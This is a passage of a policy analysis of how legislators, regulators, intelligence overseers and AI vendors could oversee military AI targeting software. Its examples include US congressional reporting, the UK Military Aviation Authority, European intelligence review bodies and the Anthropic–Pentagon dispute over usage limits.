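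Even at full strength, the test office had less control over targeting software than over aircraft or missiles. Its main leverage comes at the start of full production, a stage that software doesn't have. Programs on the Pentagon's software purchasing pathway also generally don't count as major weapons programs. The office can still choose to oversee them, but it now has half as many people to follow products that may change every week.

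### How legislators find out

Members of Congress learn about targeting from briefings, from reports that the law requires, and from documents they obtain by threatening to withhold money.

The value of briefings depends heavily on which members attend and read the material. Senator Tim Kaine read the files of about the first 46 boat strikes, the targeting criteria and the classified legal opinion. In April 2026 he told colleagues that he had found a "profound mismatch" between the strikes and the opinion's assumptions, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon’s internal watchdog to probe US attacks on boats in the Caribbean*. He could not describe the mismatch in public, so he urged other senators to read the files. Legislators can therefore sometimes see individual strike files. But 46 files is a lot for one senator to read, and the same number would cover only about an hour of the first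 day's strikes on Iran.

The Pentagon has several reporting duties related to AI targeting, but none was written for software that nominates a target, such as a warehouse, for an officer to approve. It must report annually on civilian casualties and, until 2029, on the autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed. It must also notify the defence committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, a category that mainly covers operations to kill or capture specific people.

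Required reports can also become a formality. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the AI office, said AI could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. This may be sensible for routine reports, but officials who spend less time on a report may learn less from writing it. Fluent text also makes it harder for a committee to notice that nobody looked into the question.

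Congress has more leverage through its control of funding. The defence bill passed in December 2025 withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he gave the committees unedited video of the boat strikes. Congress could similarly withhold part of Maven's budget until the Pentagon supplied the system's error rates. It would probably be more reluctant, because cutting a targeting program's funds during a war could harm troops who rely on it.

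In September 2026 three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate two reported AI failures. One was the strike on the school in Minab. The other was an aborted military interdiction. Gulf News reported that forces called it off after Special Operations Command Pacific circulated intelligence that allegedly included false information generated by AI. In their letter, the senators alluded to the danger of acting on such errors against a nuclear-armed adversary. They also asked whether there had been other serious failures that were not made public.

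That last request may be the most useful. The public learned of Minab because missiles hit a school, and of the interdiction because someone told a reporter. An inspector general could look for cases that drew no attention, such as a bad nomination that an analyst caught in time, which would show how often the software fails and how often people notice. But nobody had independently confirmed either incident in the senators' release. As members of the minority, the senators could ask for an investigation but not order one. Their party can issue subpoenas once it takes over the committees in January 2027.

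A hearing's usefulness still depends on the questions members ask. Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, three contributors to Just Security, propose in *Questions for Congress* (2026) what members should ask Pentagon officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Officials tend to answer broad questions vaguely, because they can truthfully say that a human approves every target. Vague answers are harder to give when a member asks for the median time an analyst spent on each nomination last month, the share that analysts rejected, and the number of approved targets whose evidence was over a year old. The Pentagon may have to answer in a closed session, but if it does not keep these figures, it could say so in public.

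### A 72-hour notice

Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose a stricter reporting duty for autonomous cyber weapons, which can attack computer networks without a person approving each attack. A government that authorised one for an offensive operation with possible effects on civilian infrastructure would have 72 hours to notify a legislative committee cleared to read secrets. The notice would:

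- confirm that officials had identified who deployed the weapon and who commanded the deployment
- confirm that someone had assessed proportionality
- describe the range of targets and the foreseeable harm to others

It would leave out the intelligence behind the decision. The committee could then question in a closed session the technical staff who had reviewed the deployment, and publish a redacted summary.

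The questioning is meant to prevent empty paperwork. A false written assurance is easy to write, but several people would struggle to keep a false story consistent under follow-up questions. This is plausible, but Malik and colleagues know of no direct test among committees that handle secrets. They also acknowledge that legislators tend to avoid laborious inspections and prefer to wait for someone to raise an alarm. A dated notice would serve as that alarm, and the committee would only have to respond.

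American law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 48 hours of a single operation against a named person, but the Pentagon can report offensive cyber operations together in a quarterly briefing. Malik and colleagues propose amending the briefing law to require a separate notice for each deployment of an autonomous system.

The greater obstacle is that most oversight committees are not allowed to examine current operations. Of the bodies that Malik and colleagues compared in six countries, only the US congressional intelligence committees could receive such a notice under existing law, and only for operations under intelligence law. Australian law excludes particular operations from its committee's functions. French law withholds information about current operations and the instructions that authorised them. Germany's committee covers the intelligence services but not the armed forces'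 cyber units, and India's defence committee has no statutory right to secret operational briefings. Several of these governments gave legislators access to secrets on the condition that they would not second-guess operations under way.

Malik and colleagues prefer Canada's version of this arrangement. A Canadian minister can stop a review of a current operation only by finding that the review would harm national security. The minister must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would also require that the committee receive the record at the start, even if it has to wait to examine it.

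The 72-hour rule would miss most of the targeting systems that matter, because it covers only weapons that act without real-time human approval. Extending it to every target that software nominates would produce hundreds of notices a day, more than any committee could read. A better rule would require notice when an army starts using a targeting program in a new conflict, and the notice would include the program's test results and the error rate commanders have accepted. If this duty applied only after officials had made some internal finding, the executive could still avoid it by not making one. Malik and colleagues therefore want the deadline to run from the authorisation.

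### The Military Aviation Authority

Britain already has a regulator that can restrict its armed forces, though not their targeting. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the accident was preventable.

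The Nimrod had a safety case, a document meant to show that engineers had found the aircraft's dangers and dealt with them. BAE Systems prepared it but left more than 40 percent of the hazards open, and the officials and consultants who were supposed to check it let it through. According to Haddon-Cave, many of them assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation in which budgets had come before airworthiness. The staff reductions at the Pentagon's test office and civilian-harm teams carry a similar risk.

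The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. It writes the rules for military flying, certifies aircraft, and audits the units and companies that fly and maintain them. If it finds serious problems, it can limit or suspend an organisation's approval. The commanders who need the aircraft do not control it. Unlike a court, it is part of the ministry and employs serving officers, but it has more power over daily practice than GAO or an inspector general.

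A similar authority could certify each version of a targeting program, require a new certificate after a major change, and withdraw the certificate if the program performed badly. Officers with security clearances could staff it, so classification would be a smaller obstacle than it is for outsiders. The UK Ministry of Defence already publishes some useful information about its governance of AI in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), but the report is by the senior officers responsible for that governance, so the ministry is reporting on itself.

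Flight safety is easier to regulate than targeting, mainly because everyone involved wants to prevent crashes. A crash kills the air force's own people and is very hard to hide, and investigators can often learn from the wreckage what failed. If software mistakes a bakery for a rocket store, the strike kills people outside the army, which may record it as a success. Commanders also have a stronger reason to resist suspending a targeting program during a war than grounding a transport aircraft, because the suspension could let enemy launchers escape, whereas grounding the aircraft delays supplies.

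Testing a targeting program is also technically harder than testing an aircraft, because the program's error rate can change with the city, the season and the opponent's attempts to deceive it, while a wing obeys the same physics everywhere. Aviation regulators also don't have to decide whether a flight's mission is lawful. A targeting regulator could leave that question to military lawyers and test only whether the program works as claimed. Such testing would be valuable, but it would not cover commanders' use of an accurate program to find people they had no right to attack.

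### Intelligence oversight in Europe

Intelligence overseers deal with questions of law and with secrets as sensitive as those in a target file. Their powers differ between Norway, the Netherlands and Britain.

| Body | What it can inspect | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Norway's EOS Committee | Archives, premises and computer systems of the civilian and military services | Almost nothing itself; it can ask a court to stop unlawful bulk collection |
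| Dutch approval board, TIB | Requests to use intrusive powers, such as hacking or phone tapping | Its refusal is binding |
| Dutch review committee, CTIVD | Files, systems and staff of the civilian and military services | Binding decisions on complaints and some cyber operations; otherwise advice |
| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Warrants and the records of agencies that use them | Judges on his staff can refuse most intrusive warrants |
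| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Intelligence material, mostly about past operations | Nothing |

The Norwegian committee has existed since 1996. Parliament appoints its seven members, who cannot be sitting legislators. They inspect the services regularly, take complaints from the public and report to parliament. They can't order a service to do anything except in that one kind of case, but when they publish a criticism, a minister has to be ready to explain it to parliament. The most sensitive details, such as the identities of sources, have additional protection.

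The Dutch system for overseeing intelligence services separates approval from later inspection. If the approval board finds a minister's permission to tap a phone unlawful, the service may not tap it. The review committee can later examine how the service used the power and what it did with the data. Both bodies cover the Dutch military intelligence service, and together they are the nearest existing parallel to a targeting court combined with an auditor.

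In 2016 the Dutch review committee published a report on the military intelligence service's contributions to targeting. So an intelligence overseer can follow information at least part of the way from an intercepted phone to a bomb. But the committee's mandate covers only the service that supplied the information, so it has no authority over the air force that used it or an ally that supplied the rest.

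Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee examined the country's August 2015 drone strike in Syria that killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of the Islamic State. The committee read the intelligence on the threat he posed and, in its 2017 report, found that threat serious. But the government refused to show it key documents behind the ministers' decision. The committee could therefore say that the intelligence was sound, but not whether ministers had weighed it properly. By law, the committee can usually examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation has ended.

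Cleared outsiders at intelligence oversight bodies routinely read raw intelligence files, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to refuse a targeting inspector. A better objection is that surveillance is slower than a strike and easier to undo. A phone tap usually runs for weeks, which gives a board time to consider it, and a service can delete what it should not have collected. The legal question is also narrower, because an overseer asks whether the state had good enough reason to listen to someone's phone. Before a strike, someone has to decide whether the target is a fighter and how many civilians nearby it would be acceptable to harm. An intelligence overseer has no special competence to judge acceptable civilian harm, but it could reasonably check the phone data used to decide whether the target is a fighter.

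### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company's terms of use can set some limits where no regulator does. Anthropic had worked with the Pentagon since 2025 under an agreement worth up to $200 million, and the military could use its Claude models on classified networks. The company did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human involvement. After the January 2026 strategy called for contracts that permitted "any lawful use", Hegseth demanded that Anthropic drop both limits by February 27. After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

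Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack people on their own, and that existing law did not account for how much AI could reveal by combining scattered data about citizens. It said it supported other military work, including intelligence analysis and planning. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either forbidden use, and that the law already restricted surveillance of Americans. It objected mainly that a private company would decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Officials feared that a commander might have to settle a dispute over contract wording during an operation.

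The Pentagon had a point, because elected governments should make rules about force, and a company that can impose a humane limit could also impose a foolish or self-interested one. But the Pentagon could have refused to sign and bought from someone else without punishing the company. In their letter, the three senators described the Pentagon's treatment of an unnamed AI vendor, apparently Anthropic, as harassment. The first court rulings were mixed. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

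Neither of Anthropic's limits covered decision-support software, so neither would have prevented a program from recommending the Minab school to an officer as a target. Anthropic could object to the most extreme use and still supply a model for decision support, which was already causing concern.

A vendor is also poorly placed to inspect how the military uses its model. It understands the model better than any committee does, but it can't see what officers ask the model to do on a classified network. Anthropic told the California court that it could not alter or shut off Claude once the military was running it. That gives the Pentagon less reason to fear that a supplier will interfere in an operation, but it also means Anthropic had to trust the military to keep to the terms. The Pentagon also had alternatives, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's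 deadline. OpenAI said its agreement included similar limits, but outsiders would find those just as hard to verify.

### No international inspectorate

No international body inspects targeting software. The International Atomic Energy Agency can measure uranium, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can take samples at a factory. Both enforce treaties that define what a state may not have. No treaty does that for targeting programs, and an army could copy a program, hide it or show inspectors a different version within minutes. Attested logs might help inspectors detect a substituted version, but states would first have to agree to install the necessary hardware.

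The International Committee of the Red Cross's visits to prisoners of war are a more modest precedent. Its delegates speak to prisoners in private and report their findings confidentially to the state that holds them. States accept the visits partly because the delegates seldom publish what they see. A state might similarly let a trusted outsider observe how its staff check targets, with no files leaving the building. But while a prisoner can tell a delegate that the guards beat him, the outsider could not speak to the people the staff might kill by mistake and would have only the staff's own files to learn about them.
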